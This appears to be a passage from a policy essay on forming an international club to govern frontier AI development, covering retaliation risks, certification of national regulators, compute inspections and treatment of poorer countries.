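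Retaliation has defeated a measure like this before. In 2012 the EU began to include foreign airlines in its carbon market for flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to comply, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government do the same. The EU suspended the charge on those flights before any airline had to hand over permits for them. In an AI dispute, China could restrict exports of rare earth minerals, as it did in 2025, and the United States could withhold chips from its allies. A club would therefore be fragile without the United States, and far harder to punish if it included both the United States and the EU.

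### Who decides, and on what evidence

Countries will also disagree about who should judge whether a foreign law is good enough. If each member decides for itself, as the United States does with foreign aviation authorities, decisions can be quick but will tend to favour friendly countries. An international body would look fairer, but the countries with the leading developers may not join unless they have extra influence over it. Trager and Harack's team suggests several ways to provide this, including weighted voting and permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

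An international body may also be too slow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) warns that setting standards internationally tends to take a long time, while frontier AI changes quickly and unpredictably. It suggests working with smaller expert groups that can move faster.

Members then have to check that a certified country enforces its law. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a treaty inspectorate needs very different things from chip-based monitoring than a domestic regulator does. A domestic regulator can search offices and question engineers, while a foreign inspector sees only what the host government allows, and that government may be helping to hide a training run.

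The ozone treaty had a great advantage in enforcement because banned emissions can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and air samples later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell again. A training run leaves no such trace in the air. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing.

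Certifying countries reduces the risk that inspections will expose valuable secrets, because international inspectors would examine the national regulator and would not need to see a company's weights or code. But the inspectors would then depend on that regulator's honesty. They could test it by sending every national regulator the same deliberately flawed safety case without warning and seeing which approve it.

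### Countries with little to bargain with

A club can easily become a group of rich countries that denies technology to poor ones. Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income. For AI, a complete exemption would create a haven, because Larkfield could rent or build a large data centre in an exempt country. The exemption should cover local firms and users but not training runs above the threshold.

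Excluded countries also have alternatives. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes an emerging body that China proposed in 2025 and that would be open to any sovereign state. Its founders are betting that many governments will prefer an organisation with no other membership condition. If a club cuts poorer countries off from American chips and models, Chinese suppliers will probably offer them replacements without safety conditions.

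The club can make a better offer at fairly low cost. Trager and Harack's team propose that the international organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff to do it, and share the benefits of safe AI with them. Most poor countries have no frontier developer, so they don't need a full safety regulator. The club could certify such a country once the country has banned large training runs that lack a member's approval and agreed to admit inspectors to its data centres.
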